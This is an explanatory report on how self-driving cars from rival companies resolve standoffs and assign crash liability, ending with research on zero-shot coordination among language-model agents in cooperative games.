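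According to FAME's entry on agreement-seeking, J3216 allows cars to depart from what they agreed, and each must still drive competently whatever the others do. Car A therefore can't drive into B just because B agreed to wait. Orders from an authority are more difficult, because the car may detect a cyclist that the authority doesn't know about. It would be sensible for the car to obey an order to stop whenever stopping is safe, but to treat an order to go as permission that its own sensors can override. ETSI's study would let only senders with special permission from a relevant authority give orders, for example during a police operation or a rescue.

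### Rules that need no radio

California has a legal tie-breaker for one version of the narrow-street problem. Section 21661 of its Vehicle Code applies when two vehicles meet on a sloping road too narrow for them to pass. The driver going downhill must yield to the one going uphill and, if necessary, back up to a place where they can pass. Britain's Highway Code has similar advice for single-track roads. California's rule determines both who goes first and who reverses, two questions that safe-distance formulas leave open.

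The slope rule doesn't apply in Texas, where the Austin standoffs happened, and it wouldn't help on a level street anywhere. It could also fail on a gentle slope if two companies' maps disagree about which way is uphill. Suppose the narrow stretch is 30 meters long and rises by 1%, or 30 centimeters. If each map's elevation at each end has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters, each company gets the direction of the slope wrong about 14% of the time. The two maps then disagree on about a quarter of such streets. On half of those streets, each car expects the other to yield, and on the rest, both expect to yield. With a slope of 5%, the maps would almost never disagree.

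The rule would therefore need a minimum slope, and a second rule for flatter streets. One option is for a city to put up road signs wherever robotaxis keep getting stuck, like the pairs many European countries use to give one direction priority through a narrow stretch. Companies could also agree on an arbitrary rule for meetings between their own cars, such as "the car heading more nearly north goes first". This needs no radio and gives exactly one answer on most streets, though streets that run almost exactly east to west would need another rule. The cars would also have to recognize each other as robotaxis, because a human driver wouldn't know the rule.

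Junction rules can have gaps too. When two cars reach an all-way stop in California at the same time, the car on the left yields to the car on its right. If four cars arrive together, each has a car on its right, so all four must wait. Self-driving cars therefore need another rule to decide which car goes first.

A legal rule helps only if companies program it in the same way. None of the three American companies appears to have published how its cars apply section 21661. A regulator could find out by having a car from one company meet a car from another at low speed on a steep, narrow street. Neither company would have to reveal its code.

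### Signals that other cars can see

Cars already share their intent without radios. ETSI's study gives turn signals as an example and notes that drivers sometimes forget them or set the wrong one. Headlight flashes are less useful for settling priority because people use them to mean different things. Under the Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but many do it to mean "go ahead". A self-driving car that learned this habit from human drivers could misread a warning from another company's car as an invitation to go.

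Companies could agree on a new light signal with one meaning, such as "I will wait". In 2023, Mercedes-Benz received permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise lamps that show when its automated system is driving. Lamps like these wouldn't be enough, because they don't show what the car will do next.

Movement is harder to fake than a light or a radio message. A car that stops 15 meters before the narrow stretch has clearly left room for the other car and given up a few seconds to do it. If it creeps up to the entrance instead, it is unclear whether it will yield. Companies could make their cars' intentions clearer by having them brake early when they intend to yield and not creep once they have stopped. This would also help human drivers. But if both cars stop early, they still need a convention to decide which goes first.

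### Backing out of a deadlock

*A-DRIVE* offers a set of rules for cars that are already stuck. They work as follows:

1. A car inside the contested space has priority over a car outside it.
2. If several cars are inside, the one that would find it hardest to back out has priority.
3. If all of them are outside, they compare random numbers.

For the second rule, each car calculates the cost of yielding:

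χ = s·D + t·N

Here D is the distance from a car to a place where it could let the other car pass, N is the number of vehicles behind it, and s and t are weights. Suppose s is 1 per meter and t is 10 per vehicle. Car A would have to back up 15 meters and has one car behind it, so its total is 25. Car B would have to back up 20 meters and has no cars behind it, so its total is 20. B reverses, even though it has further to go. Without the car behind A, A would reverse instead.

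In the November standoff in Austin, the Cybercab had a Waymo right behind it, so under this rule the Waymo in front should have backed up if it could.

Cars with radios exchange these costs directly. If a human driver or a car without a working radio is involved, every car instead turns its own cost into a waiting time:

Δ = a·χ + R

where a is another weight and R a random number that breaks ties. The car starts to back up once it has waited for Δ. With a set to half a second, B backs up after 10 seconds plus R, and A after 12.5 seconds plus R. The random part has to be small. If R can be anything up to 5 seconds, A will run out of patience before B in one of eight such meetings, and the wrong car reverses. The version without radios is also less precise, because a car's sensors can tell whether there is a vehicle behind it but not how long the queue is.

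The A-DRIVE paper compares its method with a fixed rule under which cars from one direction always had to back up, using simulations of a single-track road with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction. In light traffic, the two did about equally well. In heavy traffic, A-DRIVE caused shorter delays, especially for the most delayed cars, because the fixed rule could make a car from the low-priority direction reverse several times. These results support taking queues into account, but they don't show what happens when only one of the two cars follows A-DRIVE, or when the place where a car should pull over is already full.

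The rules also favor cars that are hard to move, so a company could raise its cars' priority by overstating how hard they are to reverse or by lengthening their waiting times. In the version without radios, a car programmed to avoid reversing looks the same as one with a long queue behind it. Rival companies would therefore have to agree on the weights s, t and a, and let someone check that their cars use them. They would also need to make sure their cars can reverse safely, since there may be cyclists or pedestrians behind them.

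### A line between control rooms

When the software fails to resolve a standoff, remote assistants usually handle it, but each company's assistants can advise only their own cars. If a Waymo assistant and a Zoox assistant both tell their cars to wait, or both suggest going, the standoff continues. Direct contact between the assistants would let them agree on a simple plan, such as one car backing up 15 meters while the other stays where it is.

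Waymo, Tesla and Zoox appear to have no public agreement of this kind. One would be easy to set up, since the companies could give each other the 24-hour contact that Nevada, for example, already requires for first responders. A city could also run a single channel for all of them. An incident number and a precise location would help both sides confirm they are talking about the same two cars.

People respond more slowly than radios, so this remedy suits standoffs that have already lasted a minute or more. It would be under the most strain in emergencies, when it was most needed. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, calls from rivals would have added to Waymo's backlog of requests. Smith recalls that he and Matt Wansley had called for developers and local officials to plan together for emergencies, including lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and cars that block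 the road. A plan for several fleets would also need to specify whose cars move first.

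## Who is liable when two self-driving cars crash?

After an ordinary crash, insurers and courts look at what each driver did wrong. When two self-driving cars from different companies collide, there is no driver to blame, and both cars may have done what their developers intended. No court appears to have decided such a case, but existing law would apply, and liability would depend largely on how each company designed its cars.

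In the earlier highway example, two cars move into the middle lane from opposite sides. Suppose car A is from company A and car B is from company B. Company A's cars give priority to whichever car is further ahead, while company B's give priority to whichever signaled first. Car A is slightly ahead, but car B signaled first. Each keeps going because it predicts the other will drop back, and they collide. The crash costs company A $70,000 and company B $30,000, including what each has paid to its own injured passenger.

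Giving priority to the car ahead works well when both cars follow that rule, as does giving priority to the car that signals first. Both rules also work among human drivers, who usually notice the other car and drop back. But if being ahead and signaling first are unrelated, then when cars from the two fleets meet, both will keep going a quarter of the time and both will yield another quarter of the time.

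### Was either company negligent?

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a preliminary draft by a Columbia law professor, says that reasonable care includes every precaution whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. A court can apply this test to what a human driver did in the seconds before a crash. Engineers make a self-driving car's choices long before it meets the other car, so Talley argues that courts have to examine the car's design instead.

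At least one lawsuit has treated the car more like a driver. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) describes a December 2017 collision in San Francisco between a motorcyclist and a Cruise car that had been changing lanes at 12 miles per hour. The motorcyclist sued Cruise's owner, General Motors, alleging that the car had driven negligently. The company settled in 2018, so no court ruled on that theory.

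In the highway example, company A could have tested its cars with company B's or agreed on a common rule with company B. It could also have programmed its cars to abandon a lane change whenever another car keeps coming, whoever has priority. A court would probably focus on this last option because company A didn't need company B's cooperation to do it. Abandoning a lane change has risks too, as the Cruise car hit the motorcyclist while returning to its original lane.

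Both companies could argue that they didn't foresee the clash. That argument is less convincing after the standoffs in Austin, which gave every robotaxi company public notice that its cars can misread a rival's cars.

### A 1% difference in fault

If both companies were negligent, the result depends on the state. Talley describes three systems. Under pure comparative negligence, which California uses, each side recovers its losses reduced by its share of the fault. Most states, including Texas, use a modified version in which a party with too large a share (more than 50% in Texas) recovers nothing. A few states, such as Virginia, still follow contributory negligence, under which a negligent party can't recover anything from another negligent party.

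The table shows what company A ends up paying for the crash, if the two companies settle all the losses between them:

| Rule | A is 50% at fault | A is 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence (California) | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence (Texas) | $50,000 | $85,300 |
| Contributory negligence (Virginia) | $70,000 | $70,000 |

In Texas, going from 50% to 51% of the fault costs company A $35,300. When cars with incompatible designs crash, fault is especially likely to be split almost evenly, since neither design is clearly worse. Juries have no precise way to tell 50% from 51%.

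The passengers did nothing wrong, so each of them could also claim against both companies.

### What counts as a defect when each design is reasonable?

An injured passenger could also sue under product liability law. US courts distinguish between manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Neither car had a manufacturing defect, because both matched their designs. A warning to company A's customers would not protect the people in car B, so the passenger would have to argue that the design was defective.

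In many states, the passenger would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Each company's design is an alternative to the other's. If car A had followed company B's rule, it would have dropped back. Company A could reply that its cars would then clash with those of company C, which also gives priority to the car ahead. A design could therefore become defective, or stop being defective, when a new company enters the city.

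The fallback avoids this problem because it works with every rival's rule. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and most passengers surely expect two robotaxis not to collide. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) applies product liability law to several crash scenarios, considers what juries would do, and concludes that manufacturers are right to worry. An injured passenger would therefore have a good chance of recovering damages from at least one of the companies, and the harder question would be how the companies divide the cost.

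A paper published by Brookings argues that existing tort and contract law can handle nearly all of these liability questions. The American Law Institute, an influential association of lawyers, judges and professors, was still drafting its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026, according to a meeting notice for the project.

### How the law differs between countries

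| Place | Who pays an injured person | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US states | A company that was negligent or supplied a defective product | In force, with no federal law on liability for self-driving cars |
| Britain | The self-driving car's insurer | In law since 2018, but the full approval system is due in late 2027 |
| Germany | The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it | In force |
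| European Union | The manufacturer of a defective product | New directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |

**United States.** Congress has yet to pass a law on self-driving cars, and bills have failed in several states, including Illinois, Virginia and Washington, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Since July 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car apparently commit a traffic violation. The company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believes that the car endangered someone, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then investigates. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV can restrict,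 suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). These powers matter because AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, as critics pointed out to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

A notice doesn't determine who pays for a crash. After the highway crash, an officer could reasonably send one to each company, since California allows a lane change only when the driver can make it with reasonable safety.

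In Britain, the rule that the insurer pays first comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links it to the new approval system. An injured person doesn't need to prove that anyone was negligent. The rule also applies when a self-driving car only partly caused the accident, so a passenger hurt in the highway crash could claim from either car's insurer. That insurer could then try to recover money from the other side. The rule helps the passenger get paid sooner, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the companies.

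In Germany, a car's keeper is liable for injuries its operation causes, even without fault. For self-driving cars, the limit per accident is €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. When two cars collide, courts divide the cost mainly by how much each car contributed to the crash. They count the ordinary danger of operating a car as part of that contribution, so a company might have to pay some of the cost even if its design was reasonable.

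The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use alongside it. That could help a passenger argue that company A should have prepared for company B's cars. But the wording fits a phone and its charger better than competing companies' cars on the same highway, and courts have yet to interpret it. If both companies' cars are defective, each company is liable to the passenger for the full loss. The companies can't use the directive to claim for their damaged robotaxis, because it compensates only people and excludes property used solely for business.

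### No known claims between operators

No lawsuit or settlement between two robotaxi companies over a crash has become public, which is unsurprising because no crash between their cars has been confirmed. Insurers could also settle a minor collision privately, and both companies might prefer that to giving their software records to a rival's lawyers.

The closest cases involve two cars from the same company. In one report to NHTSA, two Waymos collided in a parking lot while both were driving themselves, and both had to be towed. The report lists the second Waymo only as an "SUV". Because both cars were its own, Waymo had no other company to claim against.

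In November 2026, an oncoming car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people were hurt, one with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). Police said speed may have been a factor. This crash is probably not evidence of how the two Waymos' driving policies interact.

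Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* reports that a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, is suing Waymo over a February 2025 crash in San Francisco. She alleges that a passenger opened a Waymo's door in front of her while a second Waymo was moving into the bike lane, leaving her no room to avoid the door. She hit the door and then the second car. Nobody has proved these claims in court. If the second car had been a Zoox, Waymo and Zoox could each have blamed the other.

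Future cases may also set little precedent if they go to private arbitration. In July 2026, a California appeals court sent an injured Cruise passenger's claim to arbitration because he had accepted the app's terms. A passenger normally has no arbitration agreement with the other car's company, unless they also use that company's app and its terms are broad enough to cover the crash.

### When a worthwhile precaution doesn't pay

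Liability also affects how much companies spend on preventing crashes. Suppose company A can take a precaution that costs $300,000 a year and reduces expected crash losses by $400,000 a year, with the savings split equally between A and company B. The precaution is worth taking overall. But if each company bears only its own losses, A saves just $200,000, less than the precaution costs, so it declines. If A were liable for both companies' losses, it would save the full $400,000 and take the precaution.

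Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its cars cause even if it did nothing wrong, is not the solution. When cars from two companies collide, each company pays for the other's half of the damage instead of its own half.

Shavell's remedy is for each side to pay for the harm to the other, but to pay the state. In his example, two people each lose $25,000 in a crash. Each bears their own loss and pays another $25,000 to the state, so both face the full cost of $50,000. Applied to company A's choice, the rules compare as follows:

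| Rule | What A saves by taking the precaution | Does A invest at a cost of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.2 | No |
| Strict liability to the other company | 0.2 | No |
| Equal shares of the fault, whatever A does | 0.2 | No |
| Strict liability to the state | 0.4 | Yes |

Shavell's model gives the general reason. Let x be the amount spent on a car's safety, n the number of times it comes close enough to another car to crash, q(x) the chance of a crash each time, and h the loss to each side. Then

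cost to the owner = x + n·q(x)·h

cost to society = x + n·q(x)·2h

An owner who minimizes only their own costs, ignoring the harm to others, will spend too little on safety. People also drive too much, because they ignore the risk that each extra mile creates for others. A bill in Washington, D.C., would charge robotaxi operators 15 cents a mile to discourage them from letting empty cars circle, according to Axios. The charge would reduce driving but not encourage safety, because the operator of the most dangerous fleet would pay the same rate as the operator of the safest.

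### Problems with paying the state

Under Shavell's proposal, crash victims get no money from the other side. He argues that people can buy insurance for their own losses, and that insurance costs less to run than lawsuits. This arrangement works better for people who can afford good insurance than for those who can't.

The proposal also gives both sides a reason to hide crashes, which would save them $50,000 in payments in Shavell's example. He expects electronic records to solve this problem for self-driving cars if the state requires reports from the cars. But companies control those records. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over its reports on a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, according to Baller Alert. California's reporting rules can also be unclear about a minor scrape between two cars of the same operator, according to InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems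 Than Necessary!’*

Shavell assumes that the two parties are strangers who decide separately, but robotaxi companies are few and can negotiate. If company B paid company A 0.15 toward the precaution, each would gain 0.05 without any change in the law. Company A might hesitate to propose this, because it would be admitting a flaw that a plaintiff could later use against it. If the companies did decide together, Shavell's rule could lead them to spend too much on precautions. A joint precaution that cost 0.6 and prevented 0.4 in losses would save them 0.8, half of it in payments to the state, so they would take it even though it wasted money. The rule would also need an exception for crashes within a fleet, where the company already bears both sides' losses.

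Companies with incompatible designs may also struggle to agree on which one should change. Suppose either company could end the clash on the highway by adopting the other's rule, at a cost of 0.3. Each would save 0.4 by switching but would do even better if the other switched, so both may wait. If both switch at once, their rules clash again. Companies that pay the full cost of crashes have a strong reason to agree on a convention, but they still have to decide which one to use.

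Higher crash costs could also make standoffs more common. In the narrow-street game, doubling each company's crash cost from 100 to 200 would cut crashes from 0.09% of meetings to 0.02%. But standoffs would rise from 94% to 97%, unless the companies had a convention or also had to pay for blocked streets.

### Rival proposals

Talley favors keeping negligence-based rules. He finds that ordinary negligence can give manufacturers and human drivers good incentives, as can strict product liability that takes the victim's own carelessness into account. Shavell agrees that a fault rule would lead manufacturers to choose the right level of safety if courts knew what that level was. Company A would then take the precaution to avoid paying for company B's losses.

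However, Shavell doubts that courts can know enough, for example about how cars should communicate to prevent crashes. A court would have to work out that the precaution costs 0.3 and saves 0.4, using figures that mostly come from the companies. Talley's analysis concerns self-driving cars among people, so it doesn't address two designs that are each reasonable on their own but unsafe together.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, is helping to draft the American Law Institute's principles, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. He has proposed judging a fleet as if it were a single driver. A company would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe system if testing before launch showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. It would also have to disclose the risk to customers through the cost of insuring the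 car. It would remain liable for malfunctions and for designs that put its customers' safety ahead of other people's. That last rule could matter for assertive driving policies that shift risk onto other cars.

This would spare courts from analyzing every crash, but an average can hide a dangerous mismatch between driving policies. For example, Waymo's injury crash rate could nearly triple because of conflicts with rivals' cars and still be less than half the human rate. Tests before launch might also not include any rivals' cars. In the highway example, both companies could pass Geistfeld's test, and company A would again have no reason to take the precaution.

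The data for such a test are also incomplete, because most companies don't disclose their mileage. California's new rules will help. They require companies to report miles driven, hard braking and immobilized vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The reports of hard braking and immobilized vehicles could also reveal near misses and standoffs that never appear in federal crash reports.

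In an article for the Cato Institute, Logue proposes making automakers liable, regardless of fault, for crashes of all cars on public roads, including those with human drivers. He argues that courts and drivers can't weigh the costs and benefits of precautions well enough for negligence rules to work. His proposal would make it easier for victims to get compensation, but Shavell's objection still applies. If each automaker pays only for the people on one side of a crash, it gains only half the benefit of a precaution.

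### Who has the evidence?

Each company holds its own cars' logs. According to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*, a Waymo that has been in a collision notifies the company's support team, which reviews the crash, and staff at the scene document it for insurance. In the United States, a company doesn't have to give its logs to a rival just because their cars collided. Once someone sues, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge can restrict who sees any trade secrets. A lawsuit is a workable way to get the logs after a serious injury, but it is too expensive when the only damage is a dented door.

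In Germany, the keeper of a self-driving car must store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and anyone who needs the data for a legal claim over an accident can request it. Under the EU's new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Britain's 2024 act provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame.

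One company's account isn't enough to establish what happened, as a 2015 dispute shows. According to Fortune (2015), a Delphi employee told Reuters that a Google car had cut off the self-driving Audi he was riding in and forced it to abandon a lane change. Delphi later disputed that the cars had come close to colliding. Neither company appears to have published its car's logs.

Even with both sets of logs, the highway crash would be hard to reconstruct. If the cars signaled 0.1 seconds apart but their clocks differed by 0.2 seconds, investigators might not be able to tell from the logs which car signaled first. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the same clock error would shift a car's apparent position by 6 meters, more than the length of most cars.

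The logs also need to include what each car detected and predicted. A standard crash recorder stores data such as speed and braking, but not one car's prediction that the other would drop back. Each company can rerun its own software on the recorded scene, perhaps to show that the crash would not have happened with a human driver in the other car, but it cannot rerun its rival's software. A neutral laboratory with access to both systems could replay the whole encounter and test which change would have prevented the crash.

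### Should a formula decide fault?

A formal rule such as RSS could simplify these disputes. Cars that all follow the rule shouldn't collide, so after a crash investigators could use the logs to find which cars broke it. In the highway crash, RSS would have required both cars to stop moving sideways once they came too close. Neither did, so both would be at fault, regardless of which was ahead or had signaled first.

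But this works only if the same numbers apply to everyone. If a court let each company use its own numbers, it could find nobody at fault in a crash like the one in the earlier braking example. A car could also follow the rule based on what it detected and still hit a car it failed to detect.

Companies might also design their cars to do only the minimum that the RSS formula requires, so a car that could easily have braked harder would escape blame. In US courts, breaking a traffic safety law often counts as negligence, but obeying it doesn't prove that a driver was careful. Courts could treat RSS the same way if regulators set its numbers. A violation would count against a company, but a company that complied could still be liable for a design that ignored how its rivals' cars drive.

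## What do these encounters suggest about other autonomous agents?

When a Zoox meets a Waymo, the two cars have to coordinate without having practiced together. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with self-driving cars from several companies that meet in new traffic situations every day. The companies can't plan each encounter together, so the paper's question is which training method they should all adopt.

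The same question applies to language models, which increasingly work as agents that write code, use websites and complete other tasks for people. Some coding tools already combine agents that run on different companies' models.

### Training without private conventions

Hu and colleagues' answer is a training method called other-play. They explain it with the lever game from earlier, in which two strangers try to pull the same lever, and nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Other-play works like self-play, except that it randomly relabels everything that could be swapped without changing the game, such as the nine equal levers. The policy then has to do well on average over all the relabelings:

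π* = arg max E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, φ is a random relabeling and J is the expected score.

If a policy picks lever 3, one of the nine levers worth 1 point, its partner's "lever 3" may be any of those nine. The choice therefore scores only 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11, instead of the 1 point it would score in self-play. Relabeling can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has its value, so every policy trained with other-play pulls that one. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses other-play, another developer can't do better with a different method, as long as the levers have no labels that both policies can read. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, agents trained with other-play also scored higher with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with self-play.

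On a level, symmetrical street, other-play would treat "the northbound car goes first" and "the southbound car goes first" as interchangeable, so cars trained with it could use neither rule. They would have to break the tie by chance, for example with random waiting times. Two companies that can communicate would do better to pick one of the rules.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that other-play also requires developers to list the interchangeable parts of a situation in advance. This is easy with ten levers but probably not on a city street.

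### Two models, two "natural" conventions

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested language models on nine small cooperative games, using two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses each move during play. A code agent writes a program for both players in advance, and the program plays without the model's help. They told the models to aim for high scores with independently developed partners.

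In the Cat and Dog game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A wall separates them. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, leave it off, or remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also quit and score a point or less. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and the pair is sure to score 10 − 5 = 5.

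Using the light could earn the full 10 points, but the players have never agreed on what it means. If they read it the same way with probability p, using it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. That is more than the 5 points from the safe choice only if p is above 75%. If two meanings are equally plausible, p is about 50% and the average is about zero.

Programs written by different models averaged −0.51 points and failed in 51% of games, about what they would get by flipping coins. Text agents from different models also scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning was inherently better, then used "light on" to mean the cat because "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the natural convention was for "light on" to mean the dog, and didn't consider quitting.

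Several code agents ordered the animals and the light's states and matched them up, but some put "on" first while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Telling the text agents that their partner was a copy of themselves made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. In the remaining cases it always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't learn from the light which animal it was.

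### The narrow tunnel

Hayler and colleagues modeled another of the nine games on a video of a standoff between two Waymos, in which each tried to yield to the other at a narrow passage. Two players start at opposite ends of a row of five spaces and have to swap places. The middle space has room for only one. The players move at the same time, and if both try to enter the middle space, both stay where they are. The best possible score is −5, and a score of −20 or worse counts as a failure.

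The results for code agents, averaged over five models, were as follows:

| Who played | Average score | Games that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves of one program | −11.5 | 7% |
| Programs from separate runs of the same model | −24.2 | 20% |
| Programs from different models | −21.8 | 17% |

Two programs written by the same model clashed about as often as programs written by different models. In the most extreme case, each of Claude Opus 4.5's programs crossed perfectly when it controlled both players, but two of three pairings between two different programs of its own failed.

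The models' explanations of their programs show how this can happen. One program by GPT-5.2 gave priority to the player starting on the left, while one by Claude Opus 4.5 gave it to the player starting on the right. If GPT-5.2's program starts on the left and Claude's on the right, both try to enter the middle, and if they trade sides, both wait. Either way, they get stuck unless one has a fallback.

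Text agents almost never failed in the tunnel. Grok 4.1 Fast crossed in all 50 games and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of them, though GPT-5.2 took about four more turns than necessary on average. An agent that makes a fresh decision every turn may be better at escaping a standoff than one that follows a fixed program. But Hayler and colleagues tested each text agent in the tunnel only with copies of itself, so it is unclear how different models would do together.

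### A shared statement of principles

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is for every developer to add a short written statement to its agents' instructions, telling them to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To check for one, the agent asks whether an equivalent signal would have worked just as well, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped. This resembles other-play, but nobody has to list the interchangeable parts in advance.

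In Cat and Dog, the statement raised the average for programs by different models from −0.51 to 4.46. Its effects elsewhere were more mixed. The table shows four games that Grok 4.1 Fast played with itself as a text agent. In the bridge game, both players must cross a bridge. If both are on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points. The card game has a safe option worth 8 points and a riskier one worth up to 10.

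| Game | Score without statement | Failures without | Score with statement | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 53% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Ten-round version of Cat and Dog | 95.8 | 4% | 50.0 | 0% |
| Card game | 7.80 | 21% | 7.78 | 3% |
| Bridge | −149.7 | 14% | −15.9 | 30% |

In the card game, the average score hardly changed, but games in which the players scored nothing became much rarer. This is a good reason to report failures as well as averages.

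In the ten-round game, the statement made the agents too cautious. Players can learn what a signal means after a round or two and then score 10 points each round, but agents with the statement took the safe 5 points every time. Hayler and colleagues consider this better than failing badly, which is reasonable for a car but may be less so for an agent whose mistakes do little harm.

The bridge result resembles what happened when Wang and colleagues gave every simulated car its own safety layer. The bridge can't have collapsed in any of the 50 games with the statement, because the average score is too high. But the agents got stuck more often, because each waited for the other to step onto it.

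For code agents, the statement helped little outside Cat and Dog and one other game. In the tunnel, failures between different models fell from 17% to 11%, which could be chance given the small number of programs. In the card game, failures rose from 3% to 16%, probably because the statement led some programs to abandon the alphabetical code they had already converged on. Banning arbitrary conventions can therefore do harm when everyone already follows the same one.

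Hayler and colleagues also gave the agents worked examples of good coordination from three other games. In Cat and Dog, different text agents averaged 4.8 points with the examples, up from 2.9 without them, but each pairing played only five games and some still lost points. With the statement, every pairing scored exactly 5.

### Do more capable models coordinate better?

In Cat and Dog, more capable models weren't reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, always turned on the light. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6% to 11% of games, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

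More reasoning had mixed effects too. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 as its effort increased, because it more often imagined a convention that its partner would share.

Chirra and colleagues, from the same research group, reported much better results later that month. They gave newer models two hours to write, test and revise a program. Each model could test its program only by pairing it with itself, but the goal was for the program to do well with programs it had never encountered. The table shows average scores over six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The first two rows show policies that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning.

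| Method | Score with itself | Score with policies from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs by different models also worked well together, and the most capable pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did best. Fable wrote alternative partner programs to test its own program against.

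The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the kitchens but poorly in Cat and Dog, so the difference can't be only that Chirra and colleagues used newer models. Their models could revise their programs, and a game of Overcooked lasts long enough for a program to watch its partner and adapt. A program can't do that in a single round of Cat and Dog. Two cars stopped nose to nose have time to adapt to each other, but they may not when changing lanes at highway speed.

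Compatibility also depends on what the developer asks for. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximize their score with copies of themselves, the more capable models did so, and the gap between that score and their score with strangers grew. A more capable model may therefore become less compatible with others if its developer rewards it only for working with its own copies.

Human Hanabi players often agree in advance on what hints mean. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written guide to one set of these conventions, then paired the models' programs with a bot that follows it. This produced the most practical result: Claude Fable 5.1's average score rose from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores when paired with itself. A specific rule that both sides know seems to work better than a general warning against arbitrary rules, at least when somebody has already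 written the specific rule.

Chirra and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the models would coordinate safely or effectively with people in the real world. The models may also have learned similar habits from similar training data, and robotaxis trained on companies' private data might not share those habits.

### An older experiment with American and Indian rules

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, describes a driving experiment with language models. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In the simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene, and each copy of GPT-3.5 chose an action such as "move to right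 lane".

The specially trained pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while two ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 did so in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025, and is many generations behind the models of late 2026.

The training also nearly guaranteed this result, since the researchers taught the two models opposite rules. A real company would program its cars with the local rule. The experiment is more useful as an illustration of how two agents with the same goal, letting the ambulance through, can each follow their instructions perfectly and still fail together.

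### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Self-driving cars have some advantages that other autonomous agents may lack. They share a physical space, so each can observe what the others do. Traffic law prevents many conflicts. A car that is unsure can usually stop, although the San Francisco power cut showed that stopping isn't always harmless.

A software agent may have no safe way to stop. If it halts halfway through a payment, the money may have left one account without reaching the other. But programmers can often make such steps reversible, so that an unfinished payment is cancelled automatically, whereas a car crash can't be undone.

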